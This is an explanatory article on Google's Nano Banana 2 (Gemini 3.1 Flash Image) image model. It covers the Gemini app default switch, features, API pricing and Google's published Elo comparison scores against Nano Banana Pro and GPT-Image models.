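# Nano Banana 2: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image model

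## The Nano Banana models and the February 2026 launch

Nano Banana 2, also called Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, is Google's image generation and editing model. Google released it on February 26, 2026, and began making it the default image model in its Gemini chatbot app the same day. Previously, the app had used the original Nano Banana for quick images and the slower, more expensive Nano Banana Pro for demanding ones. After the change, every image request went first to Nano Banana 2, for both free users and subscribers. Only subscribers could still use Nano Banana Pro, and only to redo an image that Nano Banana 2 had already made.

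Google justified the switch by saying that the new model gives everyone most of what Pro had offered. In Google's launch post, *Nano Banana 2*, Raisinghani (2026) promised Pro's knowledge, quality and reasoning at the speed of Flash, the company's line of lighter and faster Gemini models. Whether that is true matters to many people, because the Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users at the end of December 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Google rolls out Nano Banana 2 after viral success*. Non-paying users now have no other image model in the app.

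### Drawing from scratch and editing by instruction

An image generation model turns a written prompt into a picture. Its developers train it on a very large number of images paired with text descriptions, until it can produce pictures that fit descriptions that were not in its training data. One of the sample prompts under Raisinghani's post is for a pencil sketch of a pufferfish nest with visible strokes. Thousands of different sketches would fit that prompt, and the user has no original to compare the result with.

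Editing is a stricter task because the model has to make the requested change and leave everything else alone. The user supplies a picture and describes the change in ordinary words, without selecting an area by hand or working in layers. *Introducing Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, our state-of-the-art image model* (Fortin, Vernade and colleagues, 2025), published when Google launched the original Nano Banana, gives examples such as blurring the background, removing a stain from a T-shirt, removing a person, altering a pose, and adding color to a black-and-white photo.

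Leaving the rest of a photograph unchanged during an edit is hard. In the sample code that Fortin and colleagues published, the program sends the photograph and the instruction to the model together, and the model returns a complete new image. Even if only the stain on a T-shirt needs to change, the model has to reproduce the face above it. Fidelity is how closely an edited picture keeps to what the original showed, and it is separate from how good the picture looks. An edited portrait can be sharper and better lit than the original and still show a slightly different person. Google was still working on the problem in November 2026, when *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that an updated model made unrequested edits less likely in Google's image tool Pics.

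Users can also supply reference images, which are pictures whose contents they want to appear in a new image. Someone might upload photos of a chair and a room and ask for the chair in the room, or upload a cartoon character and ask for six scenes of a story. The difficulty is consistency, since the character should be recognizably the same in the sixth scene as in the first.

### From Nano Banana to Nano Banana Pro

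Earlier in 2025, Google had given Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of its fast language models, the ability to produce images as well as text. Fortin and colleagues wrote that users liked its speed and low cost but asked for better pictures and more control over them. Google responded with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, released on August 26, 2025. Its nickname came from the name "Nano Banana", which Google DeepMind, the company's AI research arm, had used when testing the model on LMArena before release, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google updates Gemini, adding powerful new AI image model* (2025). LMArena, later called Arena, is a public website where visitors compare two models' outputs for the same request and vote for the one they prefer. At launch, Nano Banana ranked first on the site among image editors, ahead of OpenAI's GPT Image 1 and Flux.1 Kontext, according to Neowin's *Google announces Gemini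 2.5 Flash Image, its state-of-the-art image generation model*.

Rankings of this kind use Elo ratings, a method that comes from chess. Each model has a score, and a computer adjusts the scores until they fit the pattern of wins and losses over many votes as closely as possible. The gap between two scores then converts into an expected share of wins:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the first model's score minus the second model's, and P is the share of comparisons in which people should prefer the first. For a 50-point lead, P = 1/(1 + 10^(−50/400)) ≈ 1/1.75 ≈ 0.57, so people should prefer the leading model about 57% of the time. Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference between scores is meaningful, so scores from leaderboards with different voters and competitors can't be compared. The formula also doesn't measure how much better the winning image was, because a vote for a slightly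 better image counts the same as a vote for a far better one.

The original Nano Banana brought more than 10 million new users to the Gemini app within weeks, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* in the AI newsletter The Batch. By mid-October it had produced more than 5 billion images, Khaleej Times reported. But its images measured only 1024 by 1024 pixels, as BGR's *Google Launches Nano Banana Pro AI Image Generator* noted. Fortin and colleagues acknowledged at the launch that Google was still trying to improve longer passages of text, character consistency and the accuracy of fine detail.

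Google addressed that list in November 2025 with Nano Banana Pro, formally Gemini 3 Pro Image. Google built it on Gemini 3 Pro, then its flagship language model, so that it could reason about a request and draw on facts before producing a picture. Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* promised legible text in many languages, from a short tagline to a long paragraph. It also promised output at 2K and 4K (roughly 2,000 and 4,000 pixels across), up to 14 input images in one composition, and a consistent likeness for up to five people.

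*Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*, also in The Batch, reported results from Google's own tests with human judges. On infographics, Pro scored 1,268 and the original Nano Banana 1,162. By the formula, that 106-point gap means judges should prefer Pro's infographic about 65% of the time. On text rendering, which is drawing correctly spelled words inside an image, Pro led OpenAI's GPT-Image 1 by 48 points, so judges should prefer it in about 57% of comparisons. Google was testing its own product, but Pro also ranked first at the time on Artificial Analysis's independent leaderboards for both generating and editing images. OpenAI released a competitor, GPT Image 1.5, in December.

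Nano Banana 2 followed about three months after Pro. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* reported Google's statement that the model is based on Gemini 3 Flash, despite the "3.1" in its formal name. Google has disclosed little else about how it built the model. By lineage, Nano Banana 2 succeeds the original Nano Banana, which also belonged to the Flash line, but most of the features in its announcement had first appeared in Pro.

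| Public name | Formal name | Release | Gemini model behind it | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1024 × 1024 pixels |
| Nano Banana Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Image | November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4K |
| Nano Banana 2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash | 4K |

### The change of defaults in the Gemini app

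The Gemini app has a menu with three modes, Fast, Thinking and Pro, which select the language model that handles the conversation. Fast is for everyday requests, Thinking is somewhat slower but does more reasoning, and Pro is for difficult mathematics and code. The name "Pro" can be confusing because it is also the name of a paid plan and part of the name of an image model. Since the launch, Nano Banana 2 has produced the first picture in all three modes.

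Nano Banana 2 replaced the original Nano Banana in Fast mode, so Raisinghani was inaccurate in describing it as replacing Nano Banana Pro across Fast, Thinking and Pro. On a product page from before the switch, Google told users to choose Fast for the original Nano Banana and Thinking for Nano Banana Pro. In *Here's where you can use Nano Banana Pro*, Google also directed people to Thinking. Google gave both accounts in *Introducing Nano Banana 2 in the Gemini app* (2026), its same-day notice to customers of Workspace, its office software suite. It wrote near the top that the new model "replaces our previous Nano Banana model" and further down that it replaces Nano Banana Pro in all three modes.

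The switch was very likely an improvement for people who made pictures in Fast mode, because it moved them from the original Nano Banana to a newer model with more features. People who had deliberately chosen Thinking mode went from Nano Banana Pro to a cheaper model that Google described as comparable, and they could be worse off if that description was too generous.

In November 2025 Google gave free users a small quota of Nano Banana Pro images, after which the app returned them to the original Nano Banana. When Nano Banana 2 became the default, they lost that quota but got many of Pro's features for all their images. Android Authority's *Nano Banana 2 brings improved image generation features to Gemini for free* (2026) made this the main news of the launch. A Google help page from after the launch set the free limit at 20 images a day. In September 2025 free users could generate or edit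 up to 100 a day, according to 9to5Google's *Google details Gemini’s daily prompt and image gen/edit usage limits*. Google warns that demand is high and that it changes these limits often, so the drop may not have come with the new model.

Subscribers can make more images with both models. The same help page lists a daily limit of 50 images with Nano Banana 2 on the Google AI Plus plan, 100 on Google AI Pro and 1,000 on Google AI Ultra, with the same limits for redoing images in Nano Banana Pro. Raisinghani had mentioned only the Pro and Ultra plans as keeping that option, but Google's table also includes Plus. Workspace customers who already had Nano Banana Pro also kept it.

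According to Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*, a subscriber makes a Pro image in the app by first creating an image with Nano Banana 2, then opening the three-dot menu beneath it and selecting "Redo with Pro". Every Pro image in the app therefore takes an extra step and some waiting. A subscriber who has used up the day's Nano Banana 2 images cannot redo any more with Pro, even if some of the Pro allowance remains.

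On March 31, 2026, Google updated its Workspace notice to let users under 18 generate images with Nano Banana 2, though only adults can edit them. Google's undated general help page excludes under-18s with personal accounts from both generating and editing images.

Some press coverage implied that Google was withdrawing Pro. In *Google reveals Nano Banana 2 AI image model, coming to Gemini today*, Whitwam (2026) wrote for Ars Technica that the new model would be the only one available from then on in the Gemini app and Google's developer tools. Engadget's *Google's Nano Banana 2 is a faster version of Nano Banana Pro* made a similar claim in its subheading. Google's own post, in which Raisinghani explained how subscribers could still use Pro, contradicts this. Thurrott's *Google Starts Rolling Out Nano Banana 2 Image Generation Model* reported Pro's status correctly, and The Decoder judged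 that the change made Pro a niche tool within the app for users who need the most detail.

Google continued to recommend Pro for certain work. Raisinghani advised using it for "high-fidelity tasks requiring maximum factual accuracy" and Nano Banana 2 for rapid generation, close adherence to instructions and pictures that draw on image search. On its image generation help page, Google added that Pro can provide more detail, "especially for images that use text rendering or for infographics", although the launch post had presented text and infographics as among the main attractions of Nano Banana 2. In the Workspace notice, Google called Nano Banana 2 "our best image model yet". Its statements together support a narrower claim, that the new model is much faster than Pro and comes close to it but still falls short on some of the work for which people chose Pro.

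### Google's claims at launch

Raisinghani's post made these claims for the new model:

- **Speed:** it works at the pace of the Flash models, which makes repeated edits practical.
- **World knowledge:** it draws on what Gemini knows and on text and images from web search, so that it can depict particular subjects accurately and produce diagrams and infographics.
- **Text:** it renders accurate, legible words and can translate the words inside an existing picture.
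- **Consistency:** it keeps up to five characters recognizable, and up to 14 objects true to their originals, within one piece of work.
- **Instructions:** it follows complex requests more strictly.
- **Output:** it produces images from 512 pixels to 4K in a range of shapes, with richer textures, livelier lighting and sharper detail.

In this list, Raisinghani presented world knowledge and text as features that only Pro had offered before, but she described consistency, instruction following, resolution and visual quality as improvements on the original Nano Banana, a much lower standard. Several of the numbers only match Pro, since five people, 14 inputs and 4K output all appeared in the November announcement. The post clearly places Nano Banana 2 above Pro only in speed, and it gives no figure. *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price* reported that the new model was around four times as fast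 as Pro, taking four to six seconds per image, and cost developers roughly half as much.

The sample prompts under the post illustrate Google's claims. One asks for 14 characters and items having fun on a farm, with each keeping its identity. Another asks for a small illustrated wildlife sign made of recycled material, with English lettering, and a follow-up moves the scene to India and translates the lettering into Hindi. A third asks for the Clos Lucé museum in a Cubist style and tells the model to search for pictures of it first. Google chose these examples, as Whitwam pointed out, so they don't show how often the model succeeds.

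Some of the figures are lower in the Gemini app. Google said in its Workspace notice that the limit there is ten objects instead of 14, and that the resolution is 1K for free users and 2K for paying users. Free users therefore get images about as large as those from the original Nano Banana, and 4K images are not available in the app at the settings Google described.

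## How the model works, according to Google's documentation

Developers can get 4K images, which the Gemini app doesn't offer, by calling Nano Banana 2 through the Gemini API, Google's paid interface for outside software. Google's main guide to the API's image models, *Nano Banana image generation*, includes an example that creates an infographic for schoolchildren explaining photosynthesis as a recipe, with sunlight, water and carbon dioxide as the ingredients. The developer's program sends the model's name, the written prompt and permission to use Google Search, and receives an image. It then sends a second request that refers back to the first and asks for the same infographic in Spanish, and receives another image. By October 2026 the sample code named Nano Banana 2.1, an update of the model, but requests to Nano Banana 2 follow the same steps.

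### What Google has disclosed about the model

Google publishes a model card for each Gemini model, covering its basis, test results, limits and safety checks. The card for Nano Banana 2, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (Google DeepMind, 2026), states only that the model's architecture is based on Gemini 3 Flash and refers readers to that model's card. *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) in turn refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (Google DeepMind, 2025) is the only one of the three with a technical description, which identifies Gemini 3 Pro as a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer.

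A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It processes its input as tokens, small units such as fragments of words. A mixture-of-experts model contains many groups of parameters, called experts, and learns to send each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore be very large without needing proportionally more computation for each token. Nano Banana 2 probably has this design too, but Google doesn't explain what it changed between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, or between Gemini 3 Flash and the image model.

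The information on training data is just as general. Google DeepMind lists web documents, text, code, images, audio and video. It collected these from public datasets, web crawlers, licensing deals, users of Google products and AI-generated material. It gives no quantities and doesn't separately mention captioned pictures or example edits, which could teach a model to draw.

The model cards for Nano Banana 2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro don't describe how Nano Banana 2 produces images, which is the largest gap in the documentation. According to their cards, the other two models produce only text, and Nano Banana 2 adds image output. Some image generators start from random noise and refine it into a picture, others predict a picture piece by piece, and some combine the two methods. Google hasn't disclosed which approach Nano Banana 2 uses, what part of the system produces the pixels, or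 how many parameters the model has.

Google gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025, the same as Pro's. Nano Banana 2's knowledge was more than a year out of date when it launched, and it needs web search to depict anything newer than the cutoff.

### Text, reference images and video

A request can be a single line of text, and the user can add up to 14 reference images. For Nano Banana 2, Google divides the 14 into up to ten images of objects and four of characters. For Pro, it divides them into six of objects, five of characters and three that set a style. Going by these limits, Nano Banana 2 can keep more objects in a scene faithful to their reference images, while Pro can do this for one more character.

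These limits are lower than those in the launch post, where Raisinghani promised five consistent characters and 14 objects. The figure of 14 may be the total number of images, but that wouldn't explain the fifth character. Google's notice to Workspace customers also lists ten objects, so a developer would be safer planning for ten objects and four characters.

According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)*, each reference image counts as 1,120 tokens, so 14 of them cost less than a cent at the API's rate of $0.50 per million input tokens.

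Nano Banana 2 also accepts video, which Pro does not. Google suggests using it to turn a clip into a thumbnail, a poster or a summary infographic. Google Cloud puts the maximum length at about 25 minutes, without sound. Google seems to have added the feature after the launch, since Google Cloud's specification for the preview version, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, listed only text and images as inputs. The model card lists audio among the material the model can comprehend, but the API doesn't accept it for image generation.

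Google's documents also give different limits for how much material fits into one request. The model card gives a context window of up to 1 million tokens, while Google Cloud and Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, the model's page in the API documentation, both give 131,072. Pro has a similar discrepancy: Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) gives 1 million, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Image* gives 65,536. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro have windows of 1 million tokens, so the image models' cards probably repeat the numbers for the language models they are built on. Developers have to work within the lower limits, but these are still generous, since 14 reference images use only about 12% of Nano Banana 2's allowance.

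### Thinking before drawing

Nano Banana 2 can reason about a request in text before generating an image, a process Google calls thinking. According to Google, the Gemini 3 image models also generate up to two interim images to test composition and logic, and the last image from the thinking stage is the finished one. Developers can retrieve the reasoning and the interim images from the response.

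Google doesn't charge for interim images, but it charges $3 per million tokens for the reasoning text, whether or not the developer views it. A thousand tokens of reasoning would add $0.003 to the price of an image, so the main drawback of thinking is the extra time it takes.

Developers can choose between two levels, minimal and high, and minimal is the default. In Fortin and Alessio (2026), in *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model*, Google told developers that more thinking significantly improves image quality and how closely the model follows a prompt. Google's advice on when to use it is more reserved. Vernade, in *Getting the most out of Nano-Banana 2*, a guide published on Google's behalf, recommends leaving thinking off for ordinary images to save time and processing. It is worth turning on in three cases:

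- the model keeps producing nonsensical results;
- the picture is a highly complex infographic;
- the request combines image search with spatial reasoning.

The main guide says that thinking "cannot be disabled", although Vernade describes it as a switch and the model's page in the API documentation refers to it being "on or off". "Off" most likely means the minimal level, at which the model may still reason a little.

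Google hasn't published a measurement of what thinking contributes by itself. In its comparison tests, Google turned on thinking together with both kinds of web search, so the scores don't show the separate effect of each.

### Searching for facts and for pictures

With grounding, the model looks up text or pictures on the web and uses them to make an image. The developer turns it on by listing Google Search as a tool in the request. One of Google's example prompts is for a chart of the next five days' weather in San Francisco, with a drawing of what to wear each day. The forecast isn't in the model's training data, so the model has to search for it.

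Google does not pass pictures from ordinary web search results to the image model. The results might give a church's construction date and materials but leave the model without a reference for the shape of its spire. Image search, which developers request separately, provides pictures from the web as visual references. Developers can use it alone or with text search, at either thinking level.

Vernade presents this as the main feature that Nano Banana 2 has and Pro lacks. One of the guide's prompts asks for a golden-hour photograph of the main historical church in Voiron, a town in southeastern France, with the spire, the square and the surrounding mountains shown accurately. Vernade suggests that readers substitute their own hometown, which is a sensible test because they will notice mistakes that a stranger would miss. Another prompt asks for a picture of two similar butterflies, the machaon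 and the flambé (the swallowtail and the scarce swallowtail), with the differences between them highlighted. This picture needs to be accurate because a wrong wing marking would teach viewers to misidentify the insect.

Vernade shows a result for each prompt but gives no success rate. Even if the model finds the right photograph, it may not draw it accurately. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the model is still limited in world knowledge, 3D reasoning and factuality.

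Google states that the model can't use real-world pictures of people from web search "at this time", so users who want a particular person in an image have to supply a reference photo.

Users of the Gemini app didn't get the feature at first. The Decoder's *Google explains the differences between its three Nano Banana image generation models* reported that image search worked only through the API. Raisinghani's launch post had described images from web search as one of the model's strengths without mentioning this restriction. App users who had lost direct access to Pro initially didn't have the feature that was supposed to distinguish its replacement.

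In March 2026, Google's price page probably mislabeled Pro's search feature as "Web and Image Search". The main API guide and Vernade both describe image search as new in Nano Banana 2, and The Decoder's comparison lists it as missing from Pro.

Searching can add noticeably to the cost of an image. Google allowed 5,000 free grounded prompts a month, shared across the Gemini 3 models, and then charged $14 per 1,000 searches. That is 1.4 cents per search, about a fifth of the price of a standard image. One prompt can trigger several searches, and Google bills each of them. Google doesn't charge for the text and pictures that a search returns.

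### Image sizes and shapes

Google measures the model's images in tokens, as it does text. The number of tokens depends only on the image size the developer chooses. An image uses 747 tokens at 512 pixels, 1,120 at 1K, 1,680 at 2K and 2,520 at 4K.

Each step up in size quadruples the number of pixels but multiplies the number of tokens by only 1.5. At 1K, one token corresponds to about 940 pixels, and at 4K to about 6,700. If the model builds its images from these tokens, each token must represent a bigger patch at larger sizes, and some other part of the system has to fill in the fine detail. But the counts may be just a billing unit, and Google doesn't explain how they relate to the way the model generates images.

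Unless the developer specifies otherwise, the model produces a 1K image. It takes its proportions from the input picture if there is one, and otherwise makes a square. Developers can choose from 14 shapes. These are some of them, in pixels:

| Shape | 512px | 1K | 2K | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 512 × 512 | 1024 × 1024 | 2048 × 2048 | 4096 × 4096 |
| 3:2 | 632 × 424 | 1264 × 848 | 2528 × 1696 | 5056 × 3392 |
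| 16:9 | 688 × 384 | 1376 × 768 | 2752 × 1536 | 5504 × 3072 |
| 4:1 | 1024 × 256 | 2048 × 512 | 4096 × 1024 | 8192 × 2048 |
| 8:1 | 1536 × 192 | 3072 × 384 | 6144 × 768 | 12288 × 1536 |

Nano Banana 2 added the 512-pixel size and the long, thin shapes (4:1, 8:1 and their vertical versions). Vernade suggests the thin shapes for web banners, scrolling pages and comic strips. The main API guide doesn't list these shapes for Pro, but Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro)* lists all four.

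### Further edits in the same conversation

Google recommends refining a picture through conversation instead of trying to get everything right in one prompt. In Google's example, the developer makes a Spanish version of the photosynthesis infographic by sending a second request to translate the text and change nothing else. This request includes the first request's ID, so the developer doesn't have to upload the picture again. The same request can also set a new size and shape, which in the example are 2K and 16:9.

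Google charges for each round as a complete image. At Nano Banana 2's prices, the original infographic at 1K and the Spanish version at 2K would cost about 17 cents together, before any charges for text or searches.

Google advises making small changes and telling the model explicitly what to keep. To show a character from several angles, it recommends including the earlier pictures in each new request, because this helps the model maintain the likeness. The advice makes sense given the weaknesses that Google DeepMind lists in the model card:

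- Characters don't always match the input images.
- When a user draws on a picture to mark a change, the model may follow only part of the instruction and leave the ink in the result.
- It occasionally pastes pieces of the input image into the output.
- It sometimes confuses left and right.

Google DeepMind gives no rates for these errors, so users can't estimate from the card how many attempts an edit is likely to take.

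### Prices and a worked example

In March 2026, Google charged $60 per million image tokens for Nano Banana 2 and $120 for Pro. A 4K image from Nano Banana 2 takes 2,520 tokens, so it cost about $0.151.

| Size | Nano Banana 2: tokens | Nano Banana 2: price | Pro: tokens | Pro: price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512px | 747 | $0.045 | not offered | not offered |
| 1K | 1,120 | $0.067 | 1,120 | $0.134 |
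| 2K | 1,680 | $0.101 | 1,120 | $0.134 |
| 4K | 2,520 | $0.151 | 2,000 | $0.240 |

Nano Banana 2 costs half as much as Pro at 1K, about 25% less at 2K, and about 37% less at 4K. The saving is smaller at 2K because Pro's 2K images cost no more than its 1K images.

An image of about a million pixels cost $0.039 with the original Nano Banana and costs roughly 70% more with Nano Banana 2. Vernade calls this a "slight bump" and suggests 512-pixel images to pay about the same as before. Those images have a quarter of the pixels and still cost 15% more than the original model's.

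The small size is more useful for drafts. Vernade recommends generating dozens of versions of a prompt at 512 pixels, picking the best composition and asking the model to enlarge it. Suppose a designer makes 40 drafts and one final image at 4K. With Nano Banana 2, using 512-pixel drafts, the cost is:

40 × $0.045 + $0.151 = $1.95

Pro's smallest size is 1K, so the same job with Pro costs:

40 × $0.134 + $0.240 = $5.60

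Nano Banana 2 saves $3.65, or about 65%, though 88 cents of that comes from accepting smaller drafts. If the designer also made the Nano Banana 2 drafts at 1K, the total would be $2.83. Smaller drafts are fine for judging a composition, but less so for checking lettering, since Google DeepMind warns that small text is often blurry even at 1K.

Developers who can wait up to 24 hours can send the drafts as a batch job at half price, which lowers the Nano Banana 2 total to a little over $1. Without the batch discount, making the 40 drafts with Nano Banana 2 and the final 4K image with Pro costs $2.04, nine cents more than using Nano Banana 2 throughout. Either model generates the enlarged picture as a new image, so it may differ in places from the draft the designer chose.

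Text charges are small by comparison, but Google's listings of them have caused some confusion. In *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user pointed out that Google's AI Studio listed $0.50 per million input tokens and $3 per million text output tokens, while the API documentation listed half as much. Both listed image tokens at $60 per million. The price page of March 2026 had the higher text rates for standard requests and the lower ones for batch jobs.

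### How fast it is

The available figures for the model's speed differ widely. The Batch reported four to six seconds per image. *Nano Banana 2 Lite pricing*, a blog post by the software company eesel AI, gives about 20 seconds and appears to draw on Google's numbers.

The 20-second figure comes from a comparison with Nano Banana 2 Lite, a cheaper model that Google released later. According to The Decoder's *Google launches Nano Banana 2 Lite for fast AI images*, Lite takes four seconds and costs $0.034 per image. Google sells Lite as its fastest image model, which would be a weak selling point if Nano Banana 2 already took four to six seconds. The 20-second and four-to-six-second figures may come from different conditions, since image size, thinking level and server demand could all affect the time. Neither figure is reliable enough for planning a product that has to respond within a few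 seconds.

Vernade adds that the original Nano Banana is still faster than Nano Banana 2 because it has no thinking step before it generates an image. People who used the Gemini app's Fast mode may therefore have waited longer for images after the switch, even if the images were better.

### The claim of 95% of Pro's capabilities

Vernade estimates that Nano Banana 2 offers "roughly 95% of Pro's capabilities at a fraction of the cost" and recommends it as the default for almost all new projects. Vernade doesn't cite a test for the 95% figure or say what it measures. It could refer to features, the share of prompts that Nano Banana 2 handles acceptably, or average image quality, which could differ widely. The figure is best read as a rule of thumb from an experienced user who was also promoting the product.

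If the 95% figure were a count of features, it would be too low in some respects. Nano Banana 2 has image search, video input, 512-pixel output, adjustable thinking and twice Pro's input limit. Pro accepts one more character reference and separate style references, and Google says it can produce a story or a set of instructions with illustrations between the paragraphs. These differences don't show which model makes the better picture from the same prompt.

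Google still ranks Pro higher on quality, and the API guide calls it the premium choice for the most complex visual work. The Decoder also concluded from Vernade's wording that Pro remained the best image model in the range. Vernade advises switching to Pro when Nano Banana 2 repeatedly fails at a prompt with many layers or strict logical constraints, and asks readers to send in cases where Pro consistently does better.

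## Google's own comparison tests

Vernade cites no test for the 95% estimate, but Google did compare Nano Banana 2 with Pro and published scores in nine categories. According to Google DeepMind's model card, people preferred Nano Banana 2's pictures to Pro's when both models generated them from a written prompt. When editing existing pictures, the two models scored about the same, with Pro slightly ahead in a few categories.

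### How Google ran the tests

Google got most of its scores by showing people two models' outputs for the same request, side by side, and having them choose the better one. It then turned the choices into Elo ratings, as LMArena does with its visitors' votes. Google used this method for pictures made from scratch, edits, and conversations in which the user asks for several changes in a row.

Experts rated educational images one at a time rather than side by side. An untrained rater might choose the more attractive of two heart diagrams and miss a mislabeled valve that an expert would be more likely to catch. Some of the material came from GenExam, a public benchmark of exam-style drawing tasks. Google also used an automatic rater, software that grades images in place of a person, to check facts and measure the variety of styles in non-photographic images.

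Google prepared two sets of prompts for the human tests. One covers newer abilities, including infographics, reasoning, lettering, doodle edits (where the user draws on a picture to mark the change) and scenes that combine several people or products. The other repeats popular requests from users of the original Nano Banana and Pro to catch regressions, meaning tasks at which the new model is worse than the older ones. This second set is useful because a model can be better on average and still do worse at something many people ask for.

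Google published only some of the results. The card has no scores for the regression prompts, the experts' ratings, GenExam or the automatic rater, and none for text rendering, doodle edits or long editing conversations. Google also doesn't state how many people took part, who they were, how many prompts they judged, or whether they could tell which model made each picture. Google can revise its cards after publication, but the scores in this one match those in the launch PDF, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* (2026).

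### Results from February 2026

Google tested Nano Banana 2 once by itself and once with thinking and both kinds of web search turned on. The scores for the model by itself are probably closest to what developers get by default.

| Category | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana 2 with thinking and search | Original Nano Banana | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 1073 ± 5 | 1079 ± 7 | 942 ± 6 | 1021 ± 5 | 1047 ± 5 |
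| Visual quality | 1129 ± 6 | 1140 ± 6 | 929 ± 6 | 1043 ± 5 | 975 ± 5 |
| Infographics (factuality) | 1074 ± 12 | 1114 ± 14 | 881 ± 13 | 1102 ± 13 | 985 ± 12 |
| General editing | 1047 ± 9 | 1065 ± 9 | 913 ± 9 | 1051 ± 10 | 995 ± 8 |
| Character editing | 1049 ± 7 | 1056 ± 7 | 952 ± 7 | 1050 ± 8 | 1025 ± 7 |
| Creative editing | 1031 ± 7 | 1023 ± 7 | 976 ± 7 | 1004 ± 7 | 1017 ± 7 |
| Objects and environments | 1018 ± 8 | 1029 ± 8 | 945 ± 8 | 1042 ± 10 | 976 ± 8 |
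| One to three input images | 1016 ± 8 | 1037 ± 8 | 919 ± 9 | 1056 ± 12 | 1014 ± 9 |
| Stylization | 1031 ± 7 | 1045 ± 7 | 862 ± 8 | 1045 ± 9 | 996 ± 7 |

On overall preference, Nano Banana 2 by itself leads Pro by 52 Elo points, which implies that people would choose its picture about 57% of the time. On visual quality it leads by 86 points, which implies about 62%. These are good results for a model that costs half as much as Pro at the standard size.

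OpenAI's GPT-Image 1.5 scored 68 points below Pro on visual quality but 26 points above it on overall preference, which suggests that people considered more than looks. The most likely explanation is that its pictures matched the prompts better. Nano Banana 2's advantage over GPT-Image 1.5, its main outside competitor, was mostly in visual quality. It led by 154 points there (winning about 71% of comparisons) and by 26 points on overall preference (about 54%).

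Nano Banana 2's biggest improvements are over the original Nano Banana. Against it, the new model should win about 68% of comparisons on overall preference, 76% on visual quality and 68% on general editing. The switch was therefore clearly an improvement, by Google's measure, for people who used the Gemini app's Fast mode.

### Which differences are large enough to count

The number after each ± sign is a margin of error. Google doesn't define it, but such margins usually mark the range that would contain the true score 95% of the time. To check whether a gap between two models could be chance, a reader can square both margins, add them and take the square root. On objects and environments, Pro scored 1042 ± 10 and Nano Banana 2 with thinking and search scored 1029 ± 8:

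√(10² + 8²) ≈ 12.8

The gap is 13 points, only just more than chance might produce. If Google's margins are standard errors, which are about half as wide as 95% margins, a gap would have to be roughly twice as large to exceed what chance might produce, so this one could be due to chance.

By the 95% reading, the editing results break down as follows:

- **Characters:** the models are tied, at 1049 and 1050. Thinking and search add seven points for Nano Banana 2, which is within the margin.
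- **General editing:** Nano Banana 2 by itself is tied with Pro. With thinking and search it is 14 points ahead, barely more than the margin.
- **Stylization:** Pro leads Nano Banana 2 by itself by 14 points, and the lead disappears when thinking and search are on.
- **Creative editing:** Nano Banana 2 leads by 27 points by itself and 19 with thinking and search, and both leads exceed the margin. Google doesn't explain what kind of edits this category contains.
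- **Objects and environments:** Pro leads by 24 points, or by the borderline 13 when Nano Banana 2 has thinking and search.
- **One to three input images:** Pro leads by 40 points, or by 19 when Nano Banana 2 has thinking and search. Both leads exceed the margin of about 14.

Pro's largest lead in the table is 40 points on input images, which means winning about 56% of comparisons. Someone putting a particular chair into a photograph of a particular room is slightly more likely to get a good result from Pro, but would often prefer the cheaper model's version.

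### What thinking and search add

Thinking and search helped most with infographics, where they raised Nano Banana 2's score from 1074 to 1114. With a gain that size, people would be expected to prefer the infographic made with them about 56% of the time. They also added 21 points in editing with several input images, 18 in general editing and 14 in stylization, all more than the margin of error. Restyling a photograph rarely requires looking anything up, so the gain in stylization probably comes from thinking.

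The gain in overall preference was only six points, and the score for creative editing fell by eight. Both changes could be due to chance. Vernade's advice to leave thinking off for ordinary images fits these results.

On infographics, Nano Banana 2 by itself trails Pro by 28 points, which is more than the margin. With thinking and search it leads by 12 points, which is less than the margin, so the result is best read as a tie. Pro can also search the web for text, but Google doesn't state whether it had search turned on in this test. If it didn't, the tie may overstate how well Nano Banana 2 compares with Pro when both have the same tools.

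It is also somewhat unclear what this category's "factuality" scores measure. Google lists its automatic rater as the method for checking facts, but the infographic scores look like Elo ratings from side-by-side comparisons. If ordinary people made those comparisons, they may have favored infographics that looked accurate, whether or not they were.

### Five characters and 14 objects

In the launch post, Raisinghani promised that Nano Banana 2 could keep up to five characters and 14 objects consistent, but the February results include no test with that many. Google published one in June 2026, when it released the cheaper Nano Banana 2 Lite. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026), the model card for Lite, has scores for Nano Banana 2 and Pro in 13 categories, including edits with up to five characters and edits with up to 14 products. These are the categories that bear most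 on the comparison:

| Category | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro | GPT Image 2 (low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General generation | 1080 ± 6 | 1018 ± 5 | 1122 ± 6 |
| Visual design | 1066 ± 9 | 1009 ± 7 | 1150 ± 12 |
| General editing | 1062 ± 8 | 1054 ± 7 | 1122 ± 12 |
| Character editing | 1044 ± 6 | 1049 ± 6 | 1054 ± 8 |
| Up to five characters | 1103 ± 8 | 1135 ± 10 | 1122 ± 11 |
| Up to 14 products | 1084 ± 10 | 1098 ± 9 | 1122 ± 14 |
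| Up to five input images | 1045 ± 8 | 1044 ± 7 | 1121 ± 10 |
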